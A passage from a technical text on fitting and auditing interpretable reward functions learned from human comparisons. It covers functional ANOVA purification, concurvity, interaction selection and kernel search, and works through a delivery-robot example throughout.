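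The two percentages measure different things. The 2011 figure is the eighth-order variance parameter divided by the sum of the variance parameters for all orders, so it describes the kernel. The 2022 figure is a sum of Sobol indices, which describe the fitted function.

An eighth-order kernel can produce a much simpler function. Suppose six of the eight features barely matter, so fitting gives them very long length scales. Their base kernel values are then close to 1 for every pair of inputs, and the product of all eight is nearly the product of the other two. That product can also represent the effect of each of those two features on its own, which makes the first-order terms redundant. A reader would see "eighth order" for a function that effectively depends on two features.

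Both fits support an interaction. In the 2011 experiments, a first-order GP had a mean squared error of 0.598 on pumadyn, compared with 0.316 for the full additive kernel. But the evidence for interactions among all eight features is weak, because three small components predict just as well. The same doubt applies to other results from 2011, such as the 99.7% share for third-order interactions in a liver disease dataset. In the regression datasets that Lu and colleagues re-examined, components of at most three features explained nearly all the variance.

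Functional ANOVA gives a unique split of one function, but several functions may fit the data. On a concrete-strength dataset, the orthogonal kernel attributed 97% of the variance to single features. Lu and colleagues also put the same constrained base kernels into the shorter product formula, $\prod_d (1 + \tilde{k}_d)$, which can't weight each order of interaction separately. Accuracy was similar, but single features accounted for only 71% of the variance. The split also can't identify which of several rewards related by potential shaping is the right one, because those are different functions.

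### Purifying a reward after fitting

Boosted trees have no kernel to constrain, but a designer can rearrange their components after fitting. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, do this by moving averages out of larger components and into smaller ones, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose the trees have put the robot's whole table into the joint component. With equal weights, purification takes three steps:

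1. Subtract the average of each row from the joint component and add it to the speed component. Both rows average 2, so this leaves 0 and 0 for slow trips, and −2 and 2 for fast ones.
2. Subtract the average of each column and add it to the crowding component. The averages are −1 for crowded and +1 for clear, which leaves +1 and −1 for slow trips, and −1 and +1 for fast ones.
3. Move the average of the speed component, 2, into the constant.

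The result is version C, which the designer would also reach by starting from version A or B. One pass is enough when the features are independent. Otherwise, subtracting the column averages can change the row averages, so the designer has to repeat the first two steps until no averages are left to move. For larger components, the procedure starts with the largest and proceeds to the smallest.

Purification can show that two interactions are more alike than they look. Suppose one reward gives a bonus for having both of two features, and another gives the same bonus for having at least one. If the four combinations of the features are weighted equally, purification gives the two rewards identical single-feature components and interactions that differ only in sign.

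Lengerich and colleagues found similar confusion in models of real data. They trained additive models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending and informs bail decisions. Many single-feature effects from one boosted-tree model had the opposite sign to those from the other models. When they purified a boosted-tree model that included pairs, its effects agreed much better with those from the other models. In a model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact.

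Fitting the single-feature components first reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In one model of deaths in intensive care fitted this way, purification still noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

Anyone who tests audits by planting faults should purify the faults too. Suppose a researcher wants to plant a pure interaction and adds a bonus of 1 when two switches are both on. With equal weights, this also adds 0.5 to the effect of each switch on its own, so a reader could notice the fault on an ordinary shape plot without looking at the interaction.

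### The plots depend on the input distribution

The components of a functional ANOVA are calculated from averages, so they depend on how often each situation occurs. Suppose the robot goes fast on half of its trips in each type of corridor, and a proportion $p$ of all its trips are in clear corridors. Fast trips score 4 in clear corridors and 0 elsewhere, so they average $4p$. Slow trips always score 2, so the average effect of going fast is $4p - 2$.

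| Trips in clear corridors | Effect of going fast | Sobol index of speed | Sobol index of crowding | Sobol index of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.6 | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | +1.6 | 47% | 26% | 26% |

The reward function is the same in every row, but a shape plot would show a penalty for speed for a busy day shift and a bonus for a quiet night shift. Each plot is correct only for its own distribution, so the designer has to label it with that distribution.

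The agent's behaviour also changes the distribution. If the robot learns to use quieter corridors, the share of clear trips may rise from 10% to 90%, which would reverse the slope of the correct shape plot for speed. The designer should therefore redraw the plots whenever the agent's behaviour shifts, even if the reward stays the same.

This reversal requires an interaction, because in a first-order reward, a new distribution of independent features only moves each curve up or down. When there is an interaction, the designer can also draw a separate speed curve for each kind of corridor. The slopes of these curves do not depend on how common each kind is.

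Lengerich and colleagues tried a uniform distribution, the observed data and a mixture of the two, and sometimes got dramatically different effects. They argue for using the true distribution, although it is seldom known. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the observed data. For a reward function, the observed data would be the trips people compared, which may be very different from the trips the agent later makes.

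Sobol indices have the same dependence, and can be dangerously small for components that matter only in rare situations. Suppose only one trip in 500 is through a crowd. The interaction between speed and crowding then has a Sobol index of 0.8%, which is below the 1% threshold that Lu and colleagues use by default to drop components. Without the interaction, the reward is 2.0 for a fast trip through a crowd and 0.0 for a slow one, when the true values are 0 and 2. The robot would then prefer the fast trip, which could hurt someone.

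### When features depend on each other

A trained robot's features are usually dependent, because it learns to go fast mainly in clear corridors. Suppose 45% of its trips are fast and clear, 45% are slow and crowded, 5% are fast and crowded, and 5% are slow and clear. Fast trips now average 3.6 and slow trips average 2, so the formulas above give speed an effect of +1.6. But fast trips score well partly because the corridor is usually clear, and the formulas count that advantage under both speed and crowding.

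*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) explains that components are uncorrelated when the features are independent, which realistic features generally are not. The generalised functional ANOVA requires only that each component be uncorrelated with every function of some but not all of its features, so the speed and crowding components may be correlated with each other.

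*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for features with a finite number of levels. With two binary features, the interaction in each cell must be plus or minus the same constant divided by the cell's probability, so that its probability-weighted sum is zero along every row and column. For the robot, this gives +0.2 in the two common cells and −1.8 in the two rare ones. Subtracting these values from the table leaves 3.8 for a clear corridor and 1.8 for a crowded one, whatever the speed. The effect of speed is therefore 0, compared with +1.6 from the formulas that assume independence.

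This split is unique only if every combination has nonzero probability. If the robot never goes fast in a crowd or slowly in a clear corridor, only the scores 4 and 2 occur. The difference of 2 points could then come from speed, crowding or any mixture. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) characterises the components when the joint density is bounded above and bounded away from zero. This condition excludes a feature that is an exact function of the others.

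The orthogonal additive kernel assumes independent features, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. When features are dependent, its single-feature components still average to zero, but its interaction components can overlap with them. Sobol indices also assume independence. If two features are identical and their components are $x$ and $-x$, each component has positive variance but their sum has none, so their shares of the variance are meaningless.

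Purification and the generalised functional ANOVA don't assume that the features are independent, but they require the features' joint distribution, which is hard to estimate when there are many features. A designer who uses single-feature averages as a shortcut in these methods is assuming independence again.

### Concurvity

Concurvity is dependence between features that lets one component be imitated by a combination of others. In the exact case, there are functions $h_1, \dots, h_D$, not all zero, and a constant $c$ such that

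$$c + h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_D(x_D) = 0$$

for every trip in the data. The designer can add any multiple of this sum to the reward without changing its fit.

Redefining features can cause concurvity. Suppose the robot's designer adds the ratio of speed to clearance as a feature but also keeps the original two. Then

$$\ln(\text{ratio}) - \ln(\text{speed}) + \ln(\text{clearance}) = 0$$

on every trip. Adding a large multiple of this expression makes the speed component slope downwards, and subtracting one makes it slope upwards. More data would not help, because the features are tied together by definition.

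In other cases, concurvity affects the reward itself as well as its plots. The three versions at the start of this section agree on every possible trip, but other rewards may agree only on the trips in the data. Suppose the data contain only fast trips in clear corridors and slow trips in crowded ones. A reward of 2 plus 2 for going fast fits them perfectly, and so does a reward of 2 plus 2 for a clear corridor. In a crowded corridor, the first reward scores going fast 2 points above going slowly, and the second scores them equally. People actually prefer going slowly by 2 points. The difference would show once an agent started to make new kinds of trip, and it might drive fast through a crowd.

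Flexible components make concurvity more likely. A designer might combine readable components with a neural network that scores the robot's camera images. If the images show how crowded the corridor is, the network can absorb some or all of the crowding component. The shape plot for crowding might then be flat even though the full reward depends heavily on crowding. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that neither the readable components nor the network is identifiable when the network can reproduce the effects of the other features. Even a linear model can do this if it has more inputs than observations.

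### Penalising correlated components

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, reduce concurvity by adding a penalty during training. The penalty is the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of components:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\big)\big|.$$

A weight $\lambda$ controls how much the penalty matters compared with accuracy. They tested it on neural additive models, among others.

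On the Californian housing data, the penalty reduced $R_\perp$ from about 0.2 to 0.05 while the validation error rose from 0.59 to 0.66, or about 12%. Sixty models were also trained with the penalty and 60 without, each starting from different random weights. The components for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, but both were small with it. The component for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, barely changed. The importance of each feature also varied less from one model to the next when the penalty was used.

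That account may still be arbitrary. When Siems and colleagues trained models on two identical features, the penalty pushed each model to use one and ignore the other, without favouring either. When the features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the output, the models tended to use the one that did. For the robot data with only two kinds of trip, the penalty could leave either speed or crowding as the sole feature, and keeping speed would give the reward that favours going fast through crowds.

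Zhang and colleagues also object that uncorrelated components can still depend on each other. For example, a standard normal variable has zero correlation with its absolute value, even though it determines that value completely. They trained neural additive models on $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$, with inputs correlated at 0.9. Stronger penalties made the components less correlated, but a nonlinear dependence remained, and each feature's separate effect was still hard to make out. They suggest penalising a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

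Zhang and colleagues also show that different sets of features can predict almost equally well. In one simulation, the output depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6, and feature 5 was roughly the square of feature 3. A model with the correct three features had a test error of 0.528, and replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised it only to 0.539. The standard deviations across five runs were about 0.01, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the correct model. They therefore recommend giving experts several good models instead of one, but accept that a single identifiable model may be enough when the main aim is predictable behaviour.

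A reward designer has both aims. The agent will optimise one particular function, and a unique split helps a reader predict which outcomes that function scores higher. The split does not show whether the function matches what people want, and a reader who sees only one set of plots may not realise that the data also support other functions.

Fitting the reward in more than one way helps find these cases. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares four ways of fitting additive models and finds that their shape plots agree closely, even though one uses steps and others use smooth curves. Where the data are dense and the features are not strongly dependent, a disagreement means at least one fit has not converged. With strongly dependent features, such as the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms in a district, the plots may disagree even if every fit has converged, because the data determine only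 the sum of their components.

Designers who learn a reward from comparisons can also prevent much of the problem when they collect the data, because they choose which trips people compare. They can show people a simulated fast trip through a crowd even if the robot would never make one. If the comparisons vary speed and crowding independently, the fit can separate their effects. This doesn't work for features that are tied together by definition, such as speed, clearance and their ratio, so the designer has to leave one of those out.

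## Choosing interactions and searching over kernels

A reward with ten features has 45 possible pairs, and people may care about only a few of them. The interaction contrast can test a pair, but it needs questions designed for that pair. A designer who already has a large set of comparisons can instead let the fit choose:

1. Fit a first-order reward, and keep all ten single-feature terms.
2. Add each of the 45 pairs in turn, refit, and record how much the fit improves.
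3. Keep the best pair if its improvement passes a threshold set in advance.
4. Repeat with the remaining pairs, and stop when none of them passes.

The pair terms should use the zero-average kernels from the previous section. Otherwise, a pair could score well just because it corrects a badly fitted single-feature curve.

### When a pair is worth adding

For a GP, the usual measure of fit is the log marginal likelihood. This is the log of the probability that the kernel gives to the data, averaged over all the functions it allows. Extra kernel parameters can only raise its best value, so the rule has to charge for them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this. In the form used by Kim and Teh (2018), in *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician*, it is

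$$\text{BIC} = \ln p(y \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{p}{2}\ln N,$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the best-fitting parameters, $p$ is their number and $N$ is the number of data points. Higher is better here, though some papers multiply by −2 and look for the lowest score.

Suppose a pair adds two parameters and raises the log likelihood by 6 nats (units of natural logarithm), which makes the data about 400 times more probable. The rule accepts the pair with 200 answers, where the penalty is ln 200 = 5.3, but rejects it with 500 answers, where the penalty is ln 500 = 6.2.

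The evidence for a real interaction usually grows in proportion to the number of answers, so a gain of 6 nats from 200 answers should become about 15 from 500. If a pair's gain is still only 6 nats after 500 answers, the interaction is probably weaker than it first looked.

The result also depends on how the designer counts parameters. If the pair reuses the length scales of its two features, its variance is the only new parameter, so the penalty at 500 answers is 3.1 and the rule accepts the pair. The designer should therefore decide how to count parameters before seeing any scores.

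The delivery robot's interaction passes easily. When 44 of 50 people choose "fast" in the clear corridor and 6 of 50 in the crowded one, adding one interaction parameter to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit raises the log likelihood by 32.6 nats, against a penalty of 2.3. If the log-odds of choosing "fast" were 0.25 in the clear corridor and −0.25 in the crowded one, each answer would add about 0.008 nats on average, and it would take several hundred answers for the interaction to pass.

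In ordinary regression models, a useless pair with two parameters can also get past this penalty, with probability about 1/N for N data points. At 200 data points that is only 0.5%, but with 45 candidate pairs, the chance that at least one useless pair gets through is about 20%. The designer can guard against this by holding out some answers and checking that each chosen pair also improves the predictions for them.

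Adding pairs one at a time can also miss larger interactions. Suppose a reward depends on three on/off switches and is 1 when an even number are on and −1 otherwise. If all eight settings are equally common, no single switch or pair of switches has an average effect, so the search stops without adding any terms.

### Taking interactions from a larger model

A more flexible model can reveal interactions that a pairwise search would miss. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, start from TabPFN, a neural network that was trained on a huge number of synthetic tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. For each row, their method (TabDistill) hides different combinations of features, records how the prediction changes, and works out which groups of up to three features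 act jointly. The groups that turn up in the most rows become terms in a GAM built from boosted trees.

They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, including TabDistill, on 79 small datasets, each with fewer than ten features and 2,000 rows. TabDistill ranked better on average than FAST, the standard greedy method for choosing pairs, with 3.5 against 4.6 on regression tasks and 3.1 against 3.8 on classification tasks. Ranks don't show how much accuracy improved, and FAST was limited to pairs. TabDistill's choices were also more stable. With 200 samples instead of 500, it chose 82% of the same interactions, and FAST chose 55%.

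Like Sobol indices, row counts can understate an interaction that matters only in rare situations, such as trips through a crowd. The designer can reduce this risk by running the count on a set that includes many such trips.

TabPFN also requires a label for each row, whereas a preference label applies to a pair of trips. A designer could fit a joint GP reward to the comparisons and then look for interactions in its scores, but Jia and colleagues did not test this.

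### Sampling the groups

Greedy methods return one answer and don't show how close the alternatives were. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Batched High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Structural Kernel Learning*, instead sample from the probability distribution over groupings, given the data. Each feature belongs to exactly one group, and each group has its own component. Their Gibbs sampler takes one feature at a time and calculates a score for putting it in each group $m$:

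$$\phi_m = \ln p(\text{data} \mid \text{feature in group } m) + \ln(|A_m| + \alpha_m).$$

Here $|A_m|$ is the number of other features in the group, and $\alpha_m$ is a constant from the prior. The sampler then picks a group with probability proportional to $e^{\phi_m}$, so apart from the prior, a group that fits 3 nats better is about 20 times as likely. It goes through the features repeatedly and discards the early rounds.

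To test the sampler, they generated functions with known groups of at most three features. The table shows how often the sampler put two features together when they really belonged together:

| Features | 50 data points | 150 | 250 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 21% | 54% | 68% | 93% |
| 20 | 6% | 11% | 20% | 71% |
| 50 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 6% |

With 50 features, the sampler also separated 98% of unrelated pairs, but only because it separated nearly all pairs. With 5 features and 450 data points, it made the opposite mistake, grouping half of the unrelated pairs together. Each data point was a numerical score, which carries more information than a comparison, so a reward with ten features would probably need well over 450 comparisons.

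Wang and colleagues keep the sampled grouping with the highest likelihood because they want to optimise the function. An auditor would learn more from the full set of samples. If speed and crowding share a group in 95% of the samples, the data strongly support that interaction, whereas 55% would leave the question open. However, groups that can't overlap don't suit some rewards. If speed interacts separately with crowding and with load, the sampler has to put all three in one group, and the reader gets a three-way component instead of two pairwise charts.

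### Compositional kernel search

The methods so far choose which features go together but leave the base kernels to the designer. Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013), in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, search over both. They use four base kernels: squared-exponential, periodic, linear and rational quadratic, which mixes squared-exponential kernels of many length scales. The search goes as follows:

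1. Fit every base kernel on every feature, which makes 40 candidates for ten features, and keep the one with the best BIC.
2. Generate new candidates from it with three moves: add a base kernel to any part of the expression, multiply any part by a base kernel, or replace one base kernel with another.
3. Fit each candidate, starting the old parameters at their previous values and the new ones at several random values.
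4. Keep the best candidate and return to step 2, up to a fixed depth (ten in their experiments).

The search moves imitate what a statistician does by hand. Adding a kernel models a pattern left in the errors, and multiplying by a kernel lets an existing pattern vary with something else.

The final expression always multiplies out into a sum of products, even if it contains brackets. If the search returns speed × (crowding + load), the reward has two components, speed × crowding and speed × load, and the designer can plot each one.

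The greedy search can miss interactions like the delivery robot's. Suppose the data contain only the two speed questions and some comparisons about energy use. The search starts with energy. Adding speed alone doesn't improve the fit because its effects in the two corridors cancel, and adding crowding alone doesn't help because both trips in a question share a corridor. Reaching the useful term, speed × crowding, takes two moves, and since the first doesn't improve the fit, a search that stops when BIC stops rising never gets there. The simple procedure at the start of this section can find the term because it can add a pair in one move.

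Duvenaud and colleagues tested the search on data from seven known kernels, with 300 points each. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the search found all the relevant structure in all but one case. When they were equally strong, it began to miss terms. In one such test, the true kernel paired feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3. The search found the second pair but treated feature 1 as acting alone. When the noise was ten times as strong as the signal, it never found more than one base kernel.

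Preference data are closer to the middle setting. If two trips differ by 2 points, the Bradley–Terry noise on that difference has a standard deviation of 1.8, and the designer sees only which trip was preferred.

On real data, the search split carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa into a long-term trend, a yearly cycle and medium-term deviations, the same components that human experts had chosen. On five regression datasets with 4 to 13 features, it had the lowest average error every time, but by small margins. Its mean squared error on concrete strength was 0.087, compared with 0.089 for the 2011 additive kernel, which includes every order of interaction, and 0.149 for a GAM with no interactions. On these datasets, interactions mattered a lot for accuracy, but searching for them did little better than including them all, so the advantage of the search is that it gives a shorter list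 of components.

### Turning a kernel into sentences

The sum of products also makes it possible to describe a model in words. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, built a system that does this, which later became known as the Automatic Statistician. It multiplies out the kernel, simplifies each product, and makes one base kernel the noun and the others its modifiers:

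| Base kernel | As the noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
| Periodic | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |
| Linear | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |

For monthly airline passenger numbers, the system found four components, one of which it described as approximately periodic, with a period of a year and a linearly increasing amplitude. It lists components by adding, at each step, the one that most reduces the error on held-out data. For 400 years of solar activity, it found eight components, but the error hardly fell after the fifth, and the report said the last three might be artefacts of the search.

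To make the results easier for readers to understand, Lloyd and colleagues removed the rational quadratic kernel, which could put a long-term trend and short-term variation into one component that was hard to describe. They also added kernels that switch on or off at a certain time. The 2013 search could not neatly represent a 70-year lull in solar activity, but the new system described it as a constant that applied from 1643 to 1716.

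Their examples have time as the only input, but the same grammar can describe interactions. Multiplying a linear kernel on speed by a kernel on crowding gives a linear function of speed whose slope depends on crowding. The delivery robot's reward fits this form: if speed is 0 for slow and 1 for fast, the reward is 2 plus speed times a slope, where the slope is 2 in a clear corridor and −2 in a crowded one.

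Most of these phrases describe the kernel, and so the kind of function rather than the function itself, which is their main weakness for an audit. "A smooth function of clearance" could describe a reward for keeping away from people or a reward for running into them. Some descriptions add details from the fitted curve, such as whether a line is increasing. Without such details, a reader could check every sentence and still miss a reversed component that would be obvious in its shape plot.

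### Language models that propose kernels

Recent methods use language models to suggest kernels, mostly for Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation looks for the best input to a function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times, and uses a GP to decide what to try next. In *Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE*, Suwandi, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a language model the data so far and ask it to combine or modify the best kernels. Their method, CAKE, then chooses a kernel by combining its BIC with the improvement it predicts at the next point. Among seven variants tested on 60 tuning tasks, CAKE had an average rank of 1.04, compared with 3.12 for compositional kernel search with the same selection rule.

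That advantage did not carry over to problems with many more inputs. In *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods on five problems with 100 to 6,392 inputs. Their own method had the best average rank, 1.2, followed by compositional search at 4.4. CAKE averaged 9.8, behind several fixed kernels, which they attribute to its practice of putting raw data in the prompt. Their method shows the language model only the formulas of earlier kernels and lets it invent new ones instead of just adding and multiplying old ones.

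A formula that a language model invents may not be a valid kernel, because it may imply a negative variance for some combination of outputs. Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026), in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, found that 22–58% of freely written kernels that passed a first numerical check failed when the scale or number of inputs changed. In their system, KERNAUT, coding agents write only a part of the kernel, such as a transformation of the inputs, and trusted code assembles the rest so that the result is always valid. On unfamiliar test functions, kernels from a group of three language models reduced the prediction error by 3% on average compared with a standard Matérn kernel, and kernels from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reduced it by 8.3%.

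All three methods select kernels for prediction or optimisation, and none favours kernels that are easy to interpret. One of the best kernels that Yun and colleagues found multiplies a Matérn kernel by the sum of two others. Multiplying it out gives two components, but each depends on all 388 inputs, so neither can be plotted.

The KERNAUT paper describes its kernels as interpretable because they are short programs that a person can read and improve. A human edit to one of them cut its prediction error by a further 5.7%. This readability helps kernel designers, but an auditor needs to understand the function that the GP learned, and a short kernel can produce a very complicated function. A designer could adapt KERNAUT's trusted assembly for auditing by having the agents write kernels for one or two features at a time and allowing the assembler only to add them.

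### Near-tied structures

A search returns the kernel with the highest score even if its lead is tiny. BIC approximates the log probability of the data under each structure, so if two structures seemed equally plausible beforehand, the difference in their BIC can be converted to odds. In the worked example, the search accepted the pair at 200 answers with a lead of 0.7 nats, or odds of 2 to 1, and rejected it at 500 answers with a lead of 0.2 nats, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. Both decisions were close, but a reader of the final reward would see only a two-way chart or no sign of an interaction.

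Near ties occur in real data too. Kim and Teh compared compositional search with their own faster version. On the solar data, the faster search chose the kernel that the original had ranked second, and on the Mauna Loa data it chose the one ranked third. Both scored very close to the best kernel. In the KERNAUT experiments, seven repeated searches with the same three language models selected seven different programs.

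When two reward structures fit the data about equally well, the choice between them can affect safety. Suppose most of the crowded trips in the delivery robot's data took place at lunchtime. A component of speed and time of day may then fit almost as well as one of speed and crowding. The reward that uses time of day slows the robot down at lunchtime but lets it go fast through a crowded corridor at 5 p.m., while the reward that uses crowding slows it down whenever the corridor is crowded.

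The designer can keep every structure within, say, 3 nats of the best, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, then find trips that the resulting rewards rank differently and ask people about them. Here, a few questions about crowded corridors at 5 p.m. would be enough to choose between the structures. Kim and Teh's search already keeps several close competitors at each stage, so it would supply these candidates with little extra computation.

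### Scores from approximate likelihoods

None of these papers uses kernel search to learn a reward. CAKE's experiments come closest, since they tune controllers for a lunar lander and a pair of robot hands, but the reward there is given in advance. Running the search on comparisons would be harder, because the marginal likelihood then has no exact formula and the designer has to approximate it.

The error in the Laplace approximation can depend on the kernel. Take a single comparison under the probit model with $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$, and a prior with mean zero for the difference in reward. By symmetry, each answer has a probability of exactly 0.5, whatever the prior variance. The Laplace approximation gives 0.490 if the variance is 2, but 0.431 if it is 20, so the second kernel loses 0.13 nats more than the first purely from approximation error. If 40 answers concern trips so different that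 both kernels treat them as independent, the errors add up to about 5 nats, roughly the penalty for two parameters at 200 answers. Expectation propagation gives exactly 0.5 in both cases, so it is a safer basis for comparing kernels. Kernels can also be compared by how well they predict answers they were not fitted to.

Kim and Teh show how far a bad approximation can mislead a search, though with numerical outputs instead of comparisons. Exact scores took too long to compute for their power plant dataset of 9,568 records, where two rounds of the original search took 95 hours. Inducing points cut this to under 3 hours in the fastest setting, but gave only a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. A search that relied on this bound made a bad choice in the third round and ended with a kernel whose exact BIC was 745.5. When they also used an upper bound to choose between close candidates, the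 search reached a BIC of 1469.6.

Yun and colleagues point out that even an exact marginal likelihood may favour overly complex kernels. They instead leave out each data point in turn and score the prediction for it. For a GP with numerical outputs, a single matrix inversion is enough to compute all of these scores.

### Kernels too complex to read

A short kernel expression can expand into many components. For example, (speed + load + noise) × (crowding + floor + time) has six base kernels but multiplies out into nine pairs, each of which needs its own chart. Errors in the expression also carry over into the components. In one of the synthetic tests by Duvenaud and colleagues, the true kernel was a product of two sums, which gives four pairs. Even with little noise, the search put an unnecessary linear kernel inside one bracket. When multiplied out, this turned one of the four pairs into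 a component of three features, which a two-way chart cannot show.

BIC does not prevent this, because it penalizes the number of parameters rather than how hard the kernel is to understand. A product of all ten features that reuses their length scales adds one parameter, so its penalty is half that of a pair with its own variance and length scale. The designer therefore has to limit complexity separately, for instance by allowing only pairs, and at most five of them. Running the search again without the limit shows how much the limit reduces predictive accuracy.

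## Auditing the components

Once the designer has fitted the reward and split it into components, someone has to check it before an agent trains on it. The audit has seven steps:

1. Replace the reward with the simplest equivalent one.
2. State the distribution of inputs behind the plots.
3. Read each shape plot alongside its error band and the amount of data at each value.
4. Compare signs and thresholds with what experts expect.
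5. Inspect the ends of each curve, where data are scarce.
6. Read the two-way charts.
7. Search for the inputs that score highest.

### Simplifying the reward

Potential shaping can turn a shape plot upside down without changing the best policy, so the auditor should remove it before inspecting the components. Jenner and Gleave propose a method in which the designer decides which rewards count as equivalent, picks a measure that is low for readable rewards, and searches for the equivalent reward that minimizes it. Jenner and Gleave count rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping, and they adjust the potential by gradient descent. Their measures include the average size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and the average change from one step to the next, which favours rewards that change gradually.

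In the goal-seeking grid, the search recovered something close to the original reward after each of three kinds of shaping, one of them random. Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations in the same grid were still noisy and hard to read after the search. In a second task, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the search removed shaping that the researchers had added to the true reward. The noise that remained in the learned rewards was therefore probably real error rather than shaping.

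A first-order reward needs no search. Suppose it depends on the current state and the next one:

$$r(s,s') = \beta_0 + \sum_d \big[f_d(x_d) + g_d(x'_d)\big].$$

Shaping it with the potential $\psi(s) = -\sum_d g_d(x_d)/\gamma$ cancels every next-state curve and leaves

$$\beta_0 + \sum_d \Big[f_d(x_d) + \frac{g_d(x_d)}{\gamma}\Big].$$

The earlier reward $2 + 2x - 3.6x'$, where $x = 1$ for a fast robot, appeared to favour speed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives a slope of $2 - 3.6/0.9 = -2$. The simplified reward is therefore $2 - 2x$, and the plot correctly shows a penalty for speed.

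In tasks that end, the potential must be zero in the final state, so the next-state curves stay in the reward for the last step. Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping changes how hard a reward is to optimise. An imperfectly trained agent may therefore behave differently under two equivalent rewards. Rewards that score whole trips, like the delivery robot's table, have no next state, so they don't need this part of the audit.

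### Reading the shape plots

The auditor should draw each plot twice, once for the trips people compared and once for the trips the agent makes, and label both. An interaction can make the two plots slope in opposite directions.

*Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out that the plots of a GAM describe exactly how it computes a prediction. But an exact plot can still rest on very little data. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets physicians inspect and edit the curves of a GAM. One model in the paper predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk peaked when systolic blood pressure was 15 points below normal for the child's age, then fell as pressure dropped further. Only 19 of the 5,000 patients in the sample were more than 20 points below normal. The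 physician thought such low readings were mostly errors, but kept the risk high for all of them because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm.

Smooth curves can hide problems in the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) fitted several kinds of GAM to records of deaths in intensive care. Models built from boosted trees showed dips in risk near systolic pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Splines smoothed the dips away. However, the trees also produced a jump at 225 when fitted to data generated from a smooth curve. A sharp step is therefore a reason to check the data and fit the component another way, but it doesn't prove that the effect is real.

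These dips may be accurate predictions, but they would be dangerous in a reward. An agent rewarded for low predicted risk could gain by letting a patient's pressure rise from just below 175 to just above it. The same applies to a well-known pneumonia model that Wang and colleagues re-edited. It predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because doctors treat them sooner, and an agent that relied on the prediction might withhold that earlier care.

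Before seeing a plot, experts should write down the sign and thresholds they expect, because people can find a reason for almost any curve. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a model of loan repayment in which the score rises as an applicant's debt grows from 0% to 3% of income. Five of them said this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the low scores anyway, for different reasons. Another wanted to ask finance experts first, and another kept the trend. Some curves are also too complicated to explain. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) notes that work on GAMs tacitly assumes people can understand any one-feature function by plotting it, an assumption that is sometimes too strong.

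The ends of the curves deserve attention. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk drops sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. A hospital would see few such patients, but an agent that controls its own speed or position can deliberately go to the end of a curve. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) warns that rewards learned from demonstrations may not generalise to states unlike those demonstrated. If a component is highest where there are almost no data, the designer should cap the feature or ask people about that region.

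Two-way charts are harder to read than curves, so the auditor can cut a chart into slices, such as one speed curve for each level of crowding, and mark the cells that contain no data. Before slicing, the auditor has to add the single-feature components back to the interaction, because the interaction alone doesn't give the full score. In the functional ANOVA of the delivery robot's reward, for example, the interaction is +1 both for a slow trip through a crowd and for a fast trip in a clear corridor, but the full scores are 2 and 4, respectively.

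### Finding the highest-scoring inputs

An agent seeks out high scores, so the auditor needs to know where they are. For a first-order reward, every input satisfies

$$R(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(x_d) \;\le\; \beta_0 + \sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_{z} f_d(z),$$

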